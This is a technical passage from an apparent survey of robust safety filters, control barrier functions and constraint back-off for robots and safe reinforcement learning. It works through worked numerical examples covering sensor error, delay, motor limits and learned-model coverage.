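When the filter sets the gripper's speed directly, only ℓ_α = α matters. If the distance sensor can be 10 mm off and α is 2 per second, the filter lowers the permitted speed by 20 mm/s at every distance, and the gripper stops when the sensor reads 10 mm. The general formula gives a margin of αe/α = e for a sensor error e, so a 10 mm error requires a 10 mm margin at any α. A larger α does reduce the effect of errors in the motion.

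The condition can also be impossible to meet. Where ‖L_g h‖ is no larger than eℓ_g, a stronger correction adds at least as much uncertainty as safety. The condition can then be met only if the robot is safe without relying on the command, which is not the case in many states.

Nanayakkara, Ames and Tabuada (2025), in *Safety Under State Uncertainty*, treat the estimation error as an error in the command. If the controller's output changes by at most L_k per unit of change in the state, an estimate that is off by e changes the command by at most L_k·e. To cover this, they add two terms to the barrier condition:

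L_f h + L_g h · u ≥ −αh + γ₁‖L_g h‖ + γ₂‖L_g h‖²

An error of size L_k·e lowers dh/dt by at most ‖L_g h‖L_k·e. If L_k·e is no larger than γ₁, the linear term covers all of it and the robot stays in the original safe set. If it is larger, completing the square for the remainder gives

h ≥ −(L_k·e − γ₁)²/(4γ₂α)

The quadratic term alone is the input-to-state safe condition, which in general guarantees only that the state stays within a somewhat larger set, however small the error. The linear term alone keeps the state in the original set if the error is below a threshold, but gives no guarantee above it. With both terms, small errors cause no violation and larger ones cause a limited violation.

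Near the joint's speed limit, the filter's acceleration command changes by α = 20 rad/s² for each rad/s of measured speed. A speed reading that is off by 0.05 rad/s therefore changes the command by 1 rad/s², which γ₁ = 1 is large enough to offset. If the reading is off by 0.1 rad/s, the joint can exceed its limit by at most 0.0125 rad/s when γ₂ = 1.

The filter can run without a value for e, and if the motors have no limits, this kind of robust condition exists whenever an ordinary barrier function does, whereas Dean and colleagues' condition has neither property. Nanayakkara and colleagues simulate a system that starts slightly outside the safe set. When the estimation error is large enough, the system diverges under the measurement-robust controller but stays bounded under theirs.

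Larger values of γ₁ and γ₂ don't always give more protection, because they can make the controller react more sharply to small changes in the estimate, which raises L_k and lowers the error it can tolerate. They also make the robot overly cautious. In a simulated corridor that extended one unit to either side of its centre line, an ordinary filter let the robot break the constraint with an estimation error of only 0.1. With γ₁ = γ₂ = 2 and the same error, the robot stayed near the centre instead of following its reference path.

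### Commands held between updates

A digital controller reads the state every T seconds and holds its command constant in between. Even with a perfect model, the barrier condition may hold at each reading and fail before the next. Breeden, Garg and Panagou (2021), in *Control Barrier Functions in Sampled-Data Systems*, compare several margins for this error. In the simplest, the assumption is that the state changes no faster than some speed Δ, so it moves by at most TΔ between readings. If the two sides of the barrier condition can drift apart by at most l₁ per unit of movement, the extra term is

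l₁TΔ

The margin grows linearly with the time step T and the robot's top speed Δ. For the speed-controlled gripper, l₁ is α, and the filter loses TΔ of room. At 0.5 m/s and ten updates per second, it loses 5 cm.

Their best margin comes from bounding h itself. Let η be the fastest rate at which dh/dt can fall between updates. Then after a time s,

h(t + s) ≥ h(t) + s·dh/dt − ½ηs²

If the filter requires dh/dt ≥ −(γ/T)h + ½Tη at each reading, with γ between 0 and 1, substitution gives

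h(t + s) ≥ (1 − γs/T)h(t) + ½ηs(T − s)

Both terms are non-negative for every s up to T, so the constraint holds throughout the interval. The extra term is now ½Tη. In the gripper example, the gripper moves at constant speed between updates, so η is zero and the filter needs no margin; the 5 cm came entirely from a loose bound.

Valid margins for the same robot can differ by many orders of magnitude. For a simulated wheeled robot with T = 0.1 s, Breeden and colleagues computed a margin of about 10⁵⁰ from an earlier formula, in which the worst-case error grows exponentially over the step. The simple linear margin was 570, a tighter version of it was 0.69, and the margin from η was 0.13. When the robot had to pass through a gap 0.3 units wide, it got through only with the margin from η.

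The room lost to that margin, T²η/(2γ), shrinks with the square of the time step T if γ is held constant, so that α = γ/T rises as T falls, but only linearly if α is fixed. At 100 updates per second and γ = 1, α is 100 per second. If h is only the distance to the wall, an α this high delays braking until too late for the brakes in the earlier example. Letting α rise this way therefore requires a barrier function that already includes the braking distance.

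### Known delays

Latency makes the filter act on an old distance. If it reads a distance that is τ seconds old and always permits the full αh, the gripper follows

dh/dt = −αh(t − τ)

Every solution of this delay equation crosses zero if ατ exceeds 1/e (about 0.37), which is a standard result. With the 127 ms delay that *Toward Real-Time VLAs* measured, the filter fails for any α above 2.9 per second, even if its model is otherwise perfect.

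Molnar, Kiss and colleagues (2021), in *Safety-Critical Control with Input Delay in Dynamic Environment*, compensate for the delay by prediction. The filter stores the commands that have not taken effect yet, runs its model forward over them, and applies the barrier condition to the state predicted for when the new command takes effect. If the gripper is 10 cm from the wall and the stored commands will carry it 2.5 cm closer, the filter permits an approach speed of α × 7.5 cm instead of α × 10 cm. With a perfect prediction, the predicted state behaves like that of a robot without delay, and the condition needs no extra term. The method assumes that the delay is known, that the model is accurate, and that the stored commands don't break the constraint, since the filter can no longer change them.

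When the prediction is imperfect, the extra term is again an error bound multiplied by Lipschitz constants. The gripper's prediction error is about its speed times the error in the delay. If the delay is known to within 6 ms, a gripper moving at 20 cm/s needs 1.2 mm of margin instead of 2.5 cm. Prediction helps less when the obstacle also moves, because a person's next movement can't be predicted from stored commands. Someone who steps forward at 1.5 m/s covers 19 cm in 127 ms.

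Kiss, Daş and colleagues (2026), in *Integral Control Barrier Functions with Input Delay*, treat an uncertain delay as a bounded disturbance and concentrate the margin near the boundary, as in the tunable condition. *Input-to-State Safety with Input Delay in Longitudinal Vehicle Control* (2022) notes that enough control effort can make safety violations arbitrarily small, and that a better predictor reduces both the violations and the effort. Prediction over stored commands doesn't cover robots with delays in their own dynamics, whose motion also depends on past states. For these robots, Kiss, Molnar and colleagues (2022), in *Control Barrier Functionals*, define safety over the whole recent history of the state.

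### Unknown, oversized and infeasible margins

Every guarantee above requires a bound on the model's error. A filter can sometimes run without one, but then nobody knows how large a violation to expect. One way to get a bound is to measure the model's errors in terms of h. *Anytime-Valid Certification of Robustness Margins for Safe Control via E-Values* (2026) works in discrete steps and defines a barrier loss, which measures how much model error weakens the barrier condition in a given step. The true condition holds whenever this loss is no larger than the filter's margin, so the method certifies a margin statistically from data. Only this one number needs a bound, rather than every part of the model. The certificate still depends on data that resemble the robot's later operation.

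A known bound may be too large to use, as the figure of 10⁵⁰ shows. Using separate terms for payload, sensor, sampling and delay errors makes the margin larger still, because this assumes all four errors are at their worst at once.

Motor limits are the more fundamental problem, because the theorems that turn any barrier function into a robust one assume that the filter can command any input the barrier condition requires. Suppose h is the distance to the wall minus the braking distance at 5 m/s², and the brakes deliver at most 5 m/s². At the boundary, the ordinary condition already requires full braking. Adding any positive margin term to that condition leaves the quadratic program with no solution. Computing the braking distance at 4 m/s² instead leaves 1 m/s² for the margin, but the robot has to start braking farther from the wall.

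Several constraints can also require conflicting commands from the same motors. Yang and He (2026), in *Joint-Feasibility Margin Feedback for Bounded-Input Second-Order Control Barrier Functions*, construct a case where an ordinary filter's command leads to a state in which either of two constraints can be satisfied, but no command satisfies both. They compute a signed number that turns negative exactly when this happens, and their controller acts while it is still positive. Kiss, Daş and colleagues derive a similar test for a barrier constraint combined with an input limit. *Robust Safety Filtering for Input-Constrained Underactuated Linear Systems* (2026) compares the corrections that a robust condition can require with what the actuators can supply across a whole region of states. Other methods build the input limits into the barrier function. *Robust Dynamic Safety Margins are Robust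 Control Barrier Functions* (2026) does so for bounded disturbances, and *Output Feedback Backup Control Barrier Functions* (2026) for errors in the estimated state.

Dean and colleagues note that engineers often add a slack variable, which lets the filter break its own condition at a high penalty. The program then always returns a command, but the guarantee doesn't apply in steps where the slack is active. In *Neural Integral Control Barrier Functions for Agile Collision Avoidance* (2026), a learned filter used its slack in 0.16% of steps when friction matched the value its models assumed, and in 1.4% when friction was 15% lower. The filter still prevented most failures when friction was 30% lower. The planner alone was unsafe on 7 of 16 obstacle layouts, while the filtered system was unsafe on one.

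### Estimating the error during operation

Instead of preparing for the worst error, a robot can estimate the current one. A disturbance observer compares the actual change in h with the change that the model predicts, and attributes the difference to the disturbance. Daş and Murray (2022), in *Robust Safe Control Synthesis with Disturbance Observer-Based Control Barrier Functions*, put this estimate b̂ into the condition, together with a bound M on its remaining error:

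L_f h + L_g h · u + b̂ − M ≥ −αh

If the disturbance's effect on dh/dt changes no faster than some rate b_h, the bound M settles at b_h/k, where k is the observer's gain. For example, if the payload's effect on the joint can change by 10 rad/s² per second and k is 100 per second, M settles at 0.1 rad/s², a twentieth of the original 2 rad/s². The filter then lowers the joint's allowed speed by 0.005 rad/s instead of 0.1 rad/s.

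The margin now depends on how quickly the error changes, not on how large it is. This suits a payload that stays in the gripper. But when the arm picks up a new part, the disturbance jumps, and the estimate is wrong until the observer converges. A higher observer gain shortens that period, but Daş and Murray warn that it also amplifies sensor noise.

A learned error model, fitted to recorded motion, can predict much of the error from the payload or the camera, so the margin has to cover only the remainder. This approach relies on a different assumption, that the error changes gradually from one recorded state to the next, because otherwise a bound on the remainder doesn't hold between those states. Dean and colleagues use their barrier condition to guide where to collect data, so that the remaining error is small enough for the filter to tolerate.

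Adaptive methods learn while the robot runs. *Robust Safety Filters for Lipschitz-Bounded Adaptive Closed-Loop Systems with Structured Uncertainties* (2026) filters the commands to an idealised reference model, while an adaptive controller makes the real system follow that model. The filter's margin covers the tracking error and the parameters the controller has not yet learned. *Minimizing Conservatism in Safety-Critical Control for Input-Delayed Systems via Adaptive Delay Estimation* (2024) applies the same idea to an unknown delay and bases its margin on the error in the current estimate. Both need the unknown part to have a known form, such as a few parameters or a single delay. A different kind of fault, such as a slipping gear, may not fit that form.

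State-dependent margins make the filter less conservative without estimating the error. Breeden and colleagues compute some of their margins from the states that the robot can reach before the next update, instead of from all safe states. This requires enough computing power to bound the reachable states at every step. The tunable condition takes much less computation, but it requires the largest corrections at the boundary, where the motors may have the least authority left. Its margin also depends on the measured h, so a sensor that overstates h shrinks the margin when the robot is closer to the boundary than it appears. With λ = 2, overstating h by 0.35 halves the extra term.

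## Theory of constraint back-off in planning and training

A chemical plant often earns the most at one of its limits, such as the highest temperature its reactor can withstand. Temperatures fluctuate, so a plant that aims for exactly that limit will exceed it much of the time. Process engineers therefore aim lower, and they call the difference the back-off. If the constraint is g(x) ≤ 0, where g might be the temperature minus its maximum, the planner or training algorithm works with

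g(x) + b ≤ 0

and the engineer looks for the smallest b at which the original constraint holds with the required probability. A larger b gives up output for no benefit. Unlike a robust barrier condition, this doesn't require a formula for the model's error, because the engineer can read b off the behaviour of the controlled system.

### Finding the back-off by simulation

Petsagkourakis, Sandoval and colleagues (2020), in *Constrained Reinforcement Learning for Dynamic Optimization under Uncertainty*, brought this idea from process control into reinforcement learning. They train a policy for a simulated bioreactor in which cyanobacteria produce a blue pigment, as follows:

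1. Train a policy with b = 0.
2. Simulate that policy many times with random starting conditions and model parameters, and record g at every time step.
3. For each constraint and time step, take a high quantile of g (say, the 99th percentile) and subtract the mean. This gives a first estimate, b₀.
4. Retrain with a back-off of γb₀, where γ is a multiplier, starting from the previous policy to save time.
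5. Simulate the new policy and count the runs that satisfy every constraint from start to finish. If there are too few, raise γ. If there are more than necessary, lower it. Then return to step 4.

Step 3 is a guess that the retrained policy will shift the average of g down to −b₀ and leave the spread around it unchanged. If so, the chosen quantile lands exactly on the limit. Steps 4 and 5 correct the guess.

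An unsafe policy can pass step 5 by luck, so the algorithm uses a lower confidence bound on the fraction of runs that satisfy the constraints instead of the fraction itself. To show with 99% confidence that the constraints hold in at least 99% of runs, a policy can have no violations in a test of 500 runs and at most two in a test of 1,000.

A second paper, *Chance Constrained Policy Optimization for Process Control and Optimization* (Petsagkourakis, Sandoval and colleagues, 2020), gives each constraint its own multiplier and chooses the values to try with Bayesian optimisation, which fits a statistical model to the results so far. The search took at most 13 rounds. It weakens the guarantee somewhat, because each round gives an unsafe policy up to a 1% chance of passing. Over 13 rounds, the chance that some unsafe policy passes could be as high as 13%. Testing the final policy once more on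 fresh simulations would bring that chance back to 1%.

### Why every new policy needs a new back-off

Suppose the arm that carries parts a distance of 1 m may not exceed 50 cm/s, and its peak speed on each trip is normally distributed around the commanded speed, with a standard deviation of 10% of that speed. A policy that keeps only its average peak speed within the limit commands 50 cm/s and breaks the limit on half its trips. The 99th percentile of its peak speed is 61.6 cm/s, so the first back-off is 11.6 cm/s.

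The retrained policy commands 38.4 cm/s. Moving more slowly also reduces the standard deviation from 5 to 3.8 cm/s, so the 99th percentile is now 47.3 cm/s and the arm is slower than it needs to be. This second policy gives a back-off of 8.9 cm/s, so the third policy commands 41.1 cm/s. That is slightly too fast, and the arm breaks the limit on 1.5% of trips. After a few more rounds, the back-off settles at 9.4 cm/s and the command at 40.6 cm/s.

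The errors could also have grown. If friction had made the slower arm jerky and raised their standard deviation to 6 cm/s, the first back-off would have left 2.6% of trips over the limit. A margin calibrated on one policy can therefore be too small for another.

### Tube model predictive control

For some robots, engineers can compute the back-off once and keep it. Model predictive control plans a short trajectory with a model, executes the first command, and plans again. The tube version plans as if there were no disturbances, and adds a feedback law that pulls the real robot back towards the plan. For a robot with linear dynamics, the deviation e from the plan then follows

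e_next = (A + BK)e + w

where A describes how the deviation would develop by itself, B is the effect of a command, K is the feedback gain and w is a disturbance from a known bounded set. The planned trajectory does not appear in this equation. So the set of all deviations that can ever build up is the same for every plan, and the robot stays inside a tube of that cross-section around whatever trajectory the planner picks. The back-off is the distance from the centre of the tube to its edge, measured towards the constraint. If the planned trajectory satisfies the tightened constraint, the real one provably satisfies the original for every disturbance in the set. The planner must also back off from the motors' limits, because the feedback uses some of their actuation authority.

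Better feedback makes the tube narrower. Suppose disturbances push the gripper by up to 2 mm in each control step, and the feedback removes a fraction k of the deviation per step, so that e_next = (1 − k)e + w. For k up to 1, the deviation never exceeds 2/k mm:

| Fraction removed per step, k | Back-off |
|---|---|
| 0 | no finite value |
| 0.1 | 20 mm |
| 0.5 | 4 mm |
| 1 | 2 mm |
| 1.5 | 4 mm |

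In the last row, each correction overshoots, so the tube widens again. Sensor errors and latency also limit how much feedback can reduce the back-off. A sensor error of up to 1 mm adds 1 mm to the back-off for any k between 0 and 1. If the feedback acts on a measurement that is one step old, no choice of k gets the back-off below about 6.3 mm.

The proof assumes that the disturbance set does not depend on the plan. The carrying arm violates this assumption because its speed fluctuates more when it moves faster. Its tube must either be wide enough for the fastest permitted motion or change width with speed. *Safe Chance Constrained Reinforcement Learning for Batch Process Control* (Mowbray, Petsagkourakis and colleagues, 2021) also points out that tube methods need an explicit formula for the uncertain dynamics, whereas reinforcement learning needs only samples from them.

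### Average, chance and worst-case constraints

How large b has to be depends on what the engineer asks for. For the carrying arm, suppose the speed error follows the same bell curve but never exceeds 40%:

| Requirement | Commanded speed | Time per trip |
|---|---|---|
| Average speed within the limit | 50 cm/s | 2.00 s |
| Limit holds on 95% of trips | 42.9 cm/s | 2.33 s |
| Limit holds on 99% of trips | 40.6 cm/s | 2.47 s |
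| Limit holds on 99.9% of trips | 38.2 cm/s | 2.62 s |
| Limit always holds | 35.7 cm/s | 2.80 s |

The three middle rows are chance constraints. To use them, the engineer must know how often errors of each size occur, and the 99.9% row depends on errors so rare that checking their frequency would take thousands of trips. The worst-case constraint in the last row needs only the 40% bound, but it gives the same answer however often, if ever, errors near 40% occur.

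Most safe reinforcement learning algorithms cap an expected cost, and an engineer can use them to enforce a chance constraint. If each step that breaks the safety limit has a cost of 1, capping the expected total cost per episode at 0.01 guarantees, by the union bound, that at most 1% of episodes contain a violation. This cap can be much stricter than necessary. If 1% of episodes contain a violation and each violation lasts 50 steps, the expected cost is 0.5, or 50 times the cap, even though the policy already meets the chance constraint.

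Mestres, Gabbita and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Probabilistically Safe Reinforcement Learning*, extend this argument to discounted costs, where each step counts slightly less than the one before. Discounting weakens the guarantee because late violations add little to the total. With the settings they use for a humanoid robot (a discount factor of 0.99, episodes of 500 steps and a target violation probability of 10%), their upper bound on the probability of a violation is greater than 1, so it guarantees nothing. They give a tighter budget that restores the guarantee but makes the constraint more conservative.

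### Back-offs for learned predictions and learned models

A back-off applied only to the current state can come too late for a machine that needs room to brake. In *Constrained Model-Free Reinforcement Learning for Process Optimization*, Pan, Petsagkourakis and colleagues (2020) therefore train a second neural network to predict the worst value of g over the rest of the run. Their controller picks the action with the highest predicted reward for which this worst value plus b is at most zero. The prediction has the same purpose as the braking distance in a barrier function. Because they adjust b by simulating the complete controller, b also covers the network's prediction errors, at least those that show up in the simulator.

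Mowbray and colleagues calculate the first back-off from the uncertainty of a learned model. They use Cantelli's inequality, which says that a quantity with standard deviation σ exceeds its mean by b or more with a probability of at most σ²/(σ² + b²), whatever its distribution. Setting this equal to the permitted violation probability p gives

b = σ√((1 − p)/p)

Because the formula works for any distribution, it requires a much larger margin than a bell curve would need. For p = 1%, it requires 9.9 standard deviations instead of 2.3. For the value Mowbray and colleagues use, one in 3,000, it requires 55 instead of 3.4. They therefore multiply b by a factor between 0 and 1, which they tune in simulation. The inequality then no longer guarantees anything, and the evidence for safety is the simulation test. The training objective also penalizes entering states where the model is uncertain, which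 discourages the policy from exploiting the model's mistakes.

Of these process-control papers, only theirs clearly separates the model used for training from the process used for evaluation. They fitted the model to 32 simulated batches of an algae reactor, trained the policy on it, and ran the policy on the reactor's original equations with randomly varied parameters. All 500 runs satisfied the constraints, which is good evidence for a violation rate below about 0.6%, though the target was 0.1%. However, the process used for evaluation was also a simulation.

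### Guarding against the worst model in a set

An engineer can specify a set of models that might be true and require the constraint to hold in all of them, instead of choosing b. Sun, He and colleagues (2024) do this in *Constrained Reinforcement Learning Under Model Mismatch* with an algorithm called robust constrained policy optimization. Each update first searches near the current policy for one that earns more reward under the worst model in the set, then projects the result back to a policy that satisfies the constraint under every model. The two steps are separate because a combined step might have no solution if the current policy already breaks the constraint.

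This also amounts to a back-off. If a policy's constraint value is 18 in the standard simulator and 23 in the worst model, a limit of 25 in the worst model is the same as a limit of 20 in the standard one. The back-off of 5 is specific to that policy, and the algorithm has to re-estimate it at every update because the worst model changes with the policy. The worst model for reward is generally not the worst for the constraint, so the algorithm has to search for both. SPiDR, by As and colleagues, avoids this search by penalising a policy where simulators disagree.

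Sun and colleagues prove bounds on the constraint violation and on the change in worst-case reward at each update. The constraint still concerns an average over episodes, so "worst case" refers to the model, not the individual run. The uncertainty set also lets the model err independently in every combination of state and action. For example, it allows a payload to be heavy while the arm brakes and light while it accelerates, which doesn't happen with a real payload. Protecting against such combinations makes the policy more cautious than the physical uncertainty requires.

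### Keeping each policy update safe

Most of these methods allow unsafe policies along the way and check the final one. Robust safe gradient flow, which Mestres and colleagues developed further in November 2026, tries to keep every policy in the training run within the constraint. Let V(θ) be the expected cost minus its budget for a policy with parameters θ, so that V ≤ 0 means the policy is acceptable. At each update, the algorithm takes the step ξ closest to the one that would most improve the reward, subject to

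αV + ∇V·ξ + (β/2)‖ξ‖² ≤ 0

where ∇V is the gradient of V, and α and β are positive numbers that the engineer picks. This is a safety filter with −V as the barrier function, except that it corrects changes to the policy's parameters instead of motor commands. The term with β is a margin for the fact that V does not change exactly linearly over a step of finite size.

With exact values of V and its gradient, and small enough steps, a policy that starts out acceptable remains so. In practice the algorithm estimates both from simulated episodes, and common reinforcement learning techniques make those estimates biased. Mestres and colleagues prove that, with high probability, V never exceeds

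c = ζ + ε + (√d·ζ′ + ε)² / (2α(β − Lh))

if the first policy is acceptable. If it is not, the excess decays towards this level. Here ζ is the bias in the estimated cost, ζ′ the largest bias in any component of its gradient, d the number of policy parameters, L a bound on how fast the gradient changes and h the largest step size. The sampling error ε shrinks as the number of simulated episodes per update grows, but the biases remain. Their advice to anyone who needs V ≤ 0 exactly is to tighten the constraint by c.

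That advice would be impossible to follow with the settings of the paper's own humanoid experiments. They used α = 0.00002 and β = 1, so a sampling error of 0.01 makes c at least 2.5 with no bias at all. Even a policy that never breaks the limit has a V no lower than about −0.02, so no policy could satisfy a constraint tightened by 2.5. The theorem also requires about 294,000 episodes per update for the cost estimate alone if the guarantee is to hold with 99% probability over the roughly 6,000 updates of one experiment, with the same sampling error and costs no larger than 1. The experiment used 4,096 parallel simulators for 24 steps each.

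Mestres and colleagues acknowledge that their experiments do not meet the conditions on episode numbers and step size, that they have no tight bounds on the biases, and that the guarantees are loose compared with the safety they observed. The quantities in c also describe only errors in estimating what happens in the simulator, so c does not include the sim-to-real gap. To handle that gap, they relied on domain randomization, varying properties such as friction, sensor errors and, for the drone, delays.

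A Unitree G1 humanoid learned to walk, squat and crawl under constraints such as keeping its base above 0.4 m in a squat. A Crazyflie, a small quadrotor, learned to reach changing targets while avoiding moving obstacles. In simulation, the method violated the walking constraint in far fewer episodes than PPO, a standard algorithm that ignores the constraint, and eventually earned similar rewards. For squatting, it was safer and better at the task than constrained policy optimization (CPO). PPO with a penalty for unsafe states did about as well, but only with the right penalty weight, which varied from task to task.

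The policies then ran on the physical robots without further training. Mestres and colleagues report that the humanoid kept to its height limits while squatting and crawling, and that the drone avoided obstacles and stayed in its arena. However, all of their violation rates come from training in simulation, and they don't report how many hardware trials they ran or how many violations occurred in them. The drone also had an ordinary, hand-chosen back-off. Its constraint required 10 cm of clearance from obstacles, so it could break the constraint without touching anything.

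### How much performance a back-off costs

The main objection to back-off is that it sacrifices performance on every run to prevent violations on some. The process-control papers measured this loss in simulation:

| Simulated process | Runs with a violation, without back-off | With back-off | Loss of output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pigment, known equations (Petsagkourakis and colleagues) | 49% | 0% | 2% |
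| Pigment, learned model (Petsagkourakis and colleagues) | 76% | 3% | 11% |
| Pigment (Pan and colleagues) | 82% | 1% | 2% |
| Heated reactor (Pan and colleagues) | 44% | 9% | 22% |

The heated reactor lost the most, although its target was only 90% of runs without a violation, compared with 95% or 99% for the others. The loss depends on both the size of the back-off and how much extra output comes from operating close to the limit. Pan and colleagues consider the loss justified because the original violation rate would be unacceptable in a chemical plant.

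These percentages overstate how much output is lost by using back-off, because the policies without it produced part of their output by breaking the constraints. It would be fairer to compare the back-off policies with the best policy that satisfies the constraints as often as they do, but none of the papers computes that policy.

A back-off can improve performance. Mowbray and colleagues compared their policy with two controllers that planned as if the model were exact. A fixed plan computed in advance scored 9 to 10% higher than their policy but satisfied the constraints in at most 7% of runs. A predictive controller that replanned at every step scored 24% lower than their policy and satisfied the constraints in 15% of runs. Random variation kept pushing it into states from which it could not find a plan that satisfied the constraints. The predictive controller had no margin, so this result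 does not show that learned policies outperform predictive controllers with a tube.

Each batch in these tests involved 6 to 12 control decisions, whereas the simulated humanoid makes 500 in ten seconds. The few results for robots also vary more widely. Constraints reduced the walking humanoid's reward only slightly, while a safety filter cut the return of the second running robot in Kushwaha and Biron's simulations by almost three quarters.

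## Simulation experiments with a known error

On a real robot, several errors occur together. An arm with a heavier payload also bends more and drains its battery faster, so if it hits a wall, it's hard to tell which error was responsible. In a simulator, an experimenter can change only the mass and rerun the same policy from the same starting positions with the same random noise, so any new violation is due to the change in mass.

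*Neural Integral Control Barrier Functions for Agile Collision Avoidance* lowered the friction of the simulated robot and left every model in the controller unchanged. With 30% less friction, the robot reached its goal on 11 of 16 obstacle layouts with the safety filter and on 6 with the planner alone. It was also safer with the filter, but the difference in safety was not quite statistically significant with only 16 layouts (p = 0.07).

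Testing errors separately also shows that different kinds can have opposite effects. As described earlier, Roldan Sanchez and colleagues found that their planner broke safety limits when its motion model was wrong, but stopped short of the goal when its distances were noisy. They also replaced the exact distances with estimates from a neural network, which worked just as well when the network was trained on the whole workspace. A network trained on only half of the workspace predicted danger where there was none, and the robot again stopped short.

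### A learned model with a 95% margin

Kushwaha and Biron ran the most detailed experiment of this kind, on a safety filter whose model comes from data. A robot's equations of motion are usually nonlinear, which makes a filter harder to compute. A Koopman model avoids this by adding extra quantities to the state, in this case up to 256 functions that each depend on how close the state is to some reference state. The longer list of numbers, z, then changes almost linearly:

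z_next ≈ Az + Bu

Regression on recorded motion gives the matrices A and B. Because z still contains the original positions and speeds, a limit on any one of them is linear in z. The filter therefore remains a small quadratic program that takes less than 0.2 milliseconds to solve.

The model is approximate, so the filter needs a margin. Kushwaha and Biron measured how far the model's predictions of h were from the true values in episodes they had not used for the regression, and set the margin at the 95th percentile of that error. Coverage, their term for the share of steps in which the error stays within the margin, is therefore 95% on these episodes.

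They then trained policies on tasks that included balancing a pole on a cart, flying a quadrotor in two or three dimensions, and making two simulated robots, Walker and HalfCheetah, run without exceeding a speed limit.

### Why coverage fell to 0.03

Coverage was between 0.94 and 0.96 on new episodes of the policy that had collected the data. On trained policies, it fell as low as 0.03 for the quadrotors and 0.002 for HalfCheetah. Median coverage was 0.31 for quadrotors following a path in three dimensions. Coverage generally fell as a policy's actions differed more from those of the collection policy.

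The cause was too little variation in the data, which came from a trained controller with a little random noise added to its actions. In a typical case, the standard deviation was 0.02 for the noise and about 0.11 for the actions, so only about (0.02/0.11)² ≈ 3% of the variance in the actions was independent of the state.

If the arm always brakes the same way at each distance from the wall, the recordings show it slowing down near the wall, but regression can't separate the effect of the brakes from the effect of anything else that changes with distance. A model fitted with the wrong cause for the slowing still predicts the arm's motion well under this policy, but not under one that brakes differently.

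On the three-dimensional quadrotor, the model's estimates of how the four motors affect vertical speed were off by +37%, +352%, +92% and −238%. The last estimate has the wrong sign, so the model predicts that more thrust from that motor would push the quadrotor down. The usual check did not reveal these errors, because coverage on the collection policy's own flights remained close to 95%.

Kushwaha and Biron tried three remedies on two quadrotor tasks:

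- **More varied data.** Raising the noise from 0.02 to 0.3 reduced the errors in the motor effects to 0.1% in two dimensions and at most 25% in three. For the policies furthest from the collection policy, coverage in two dimensions had been at most 0.04 and now ranged from 0.18 to 0.96. In three dimensions, the range moved up from 0.17–0.52 to 0.83–0.98.
- **A larger margin.** They kept the poor model and recalculated the margin from the new policy's own flights. This restored coverage, but the margins grew by a factor of 5 to 13, leaving the motors too little actuation authority to satisfy the altitude constraints reliably.
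- **Data from the new policy.** A model fitted to that policy's own flights had a coverage of 0.96.

A larger margin cannot compensate for a wrong model because the filter also uses the model to choose its correction. If the model has the wrong sign for a motor's effect, a larger margin makes the filter push harder in the wrong direction.

With the more varied data, median coverage on trained policies was between 0.88 and 0.96 for the quadrotors, but only 0.64 for Walker and 0.53 for HalfCheetah, probably because the model represents foot contacts poorly. For these two robots, Kushwaha and Biron also adjusted the margin during training. They raised it after each error outside the margin and lowered it by one nineteenth as much after each error inside, which moved coverage towards 95%. Without this adjustment, the share of steps over the speed limit was 31.9% instead of 2.4% on Walker and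 72.3% instead of zero on HalfCheetah.

The 95% margin comes from conformal prediction, a statistical method that assumes the calibration data and later data are exchangeable, meaning that their joint probability does not depend on their order. A new policy visits different states, which breaks this assumption. *Robust Conformal CBF and CLF Controllers via Iterative Policy Updates* (2026) calculates the most a policy update can shift the data, so that a probabilistic safety guarantee carries over to the updated policy.

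### Where coverage matters

Because a prediction error matters only if it exceeds the margin plus the surplus (the executed command's excess over the filter's minimum), Kushwaha and Biron counted the steps in which the surplus was smaller than the margin, and measured coverage on those steps alone. The last column shows the smallest margin that passed their safety test, as a multiple of the margin in use:

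| Task | Steps near a boundary | Coverage on those steps | Steps that broke the filter's requirement | Margin that passed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quadrotor (four tasks) | 0–2.8% | 0.92–0.96 | at most 0.1% | 0 |
| Pole, balancing | 3.2% | 1.00 | 0% | 0 |
| Pole, tracking | 18.5% | 1.00 | 0% | 0 |
| Walker | 68.7% | 0.97 | 1.9% | 2 to 4 |
| HalfCheetah | 99.0% | 0.95 | 4.8% | 1 to 2 |

Coverage on Walker was slightly better than on the quadrotors, but Walker broke the requirement about twenty times as often because it spent most of its time near the limit. Even 97% coverage is too low for a policy that seeks out the limit.

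The quadrotor and pole policies did not need a margin and lost no reward. The filter made little difference for the quadrotors, which were nearly safe with it switched off. Without the filter, the pole policies broke a constraint in 15% to 30% of episodes.

The running robots needed more margin. Walker exceeded its speed limit in only 2.4% of steps, but 80% of its episodes contained a violation. For HalfCheetah, 28% of episodes did. The margins that passed the test reduced both figures to 0.1%, largely because the robots moved slowly. Walker's return fell from about 2,550 to 320, and HalfCheetah's from 2,710 to 1,880.

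### Delay, extra mass and the limits of the motors

Kushwaha and Biron also tested the trained policies with one change to the robot at a time. A delay of one control step made the pole violate its constraints in almost every episode but caused no violations on the quadrotors. A constant downward force equal to 3% of the quadrotor's weight also caused none. With 5% extra mass, however, the quadrotor fell below its minimum altitude in every three-dimensional episode.

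This quadrotor's thrust can vary by only 10% around the level needed to hover at its normal weight, so it can accelerate upwards at no more than 0.98 m/s². With 5% extra mass, half of the spare thrust supports the additional weight, and the maximum upward acceleration falls to 0.47 m/s². The thrust command that held altitude at the normal weight now makes the quadrotor accelerate downwards at 0.47 m/s².

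To test whether the learned model caused the failures, Kushwaha and Biron replaced it with the simulator's own equations for the unmodified robot, which predict that robot's next value of h between 10 and 1,000 times more accurately. The heavier quadrotor still failed in every three-dimensional episode, and the delayed pole failed in at least 93% of episodes. The only clear improvement was in one quadrotor task with 5% less mass, where unsafe episodes fell from 26% to 4%. Kushwaha and Biron conclude that the changes to the robot and the limits of the motors caused the failures, not the learned model.

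Most of the heavier quadrotors could still fly safely with a larger margin, even though the equations in this comparison assumed the normal mass. When Kushwaha and Biron chose margins for a random mixture of the changes, most three-dimensional policies needed two to eight times the original margin. Unsafe episodes at the higher mass then fell from 100% to between 0% and 16%, depending on the policy, because the remaining thrust was usually enough if the filter intervened earlier. Average return rose slightly because fewer episodes ended in failure. No margin was large enough to make the delayed pole safe.

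The effect of a mass error varies widely between machines. In *Learning When to Act* (2026), a simulated quadrotor with a 9.0° safety margin tolerated mass errors of 30% in either direction, and its safety monitor intervened in at most 0.2% of steps. A pendulum with a 1.9° margin needed intervention in 30% of steps when it was 30% lighter than modelled, but only 5% when it was 30% heavier. The lighter pendulum swings faster than the monitor predicts. The two machines differ in many ways besides their margins, so these results do not show how large a margin a given mass error requires.

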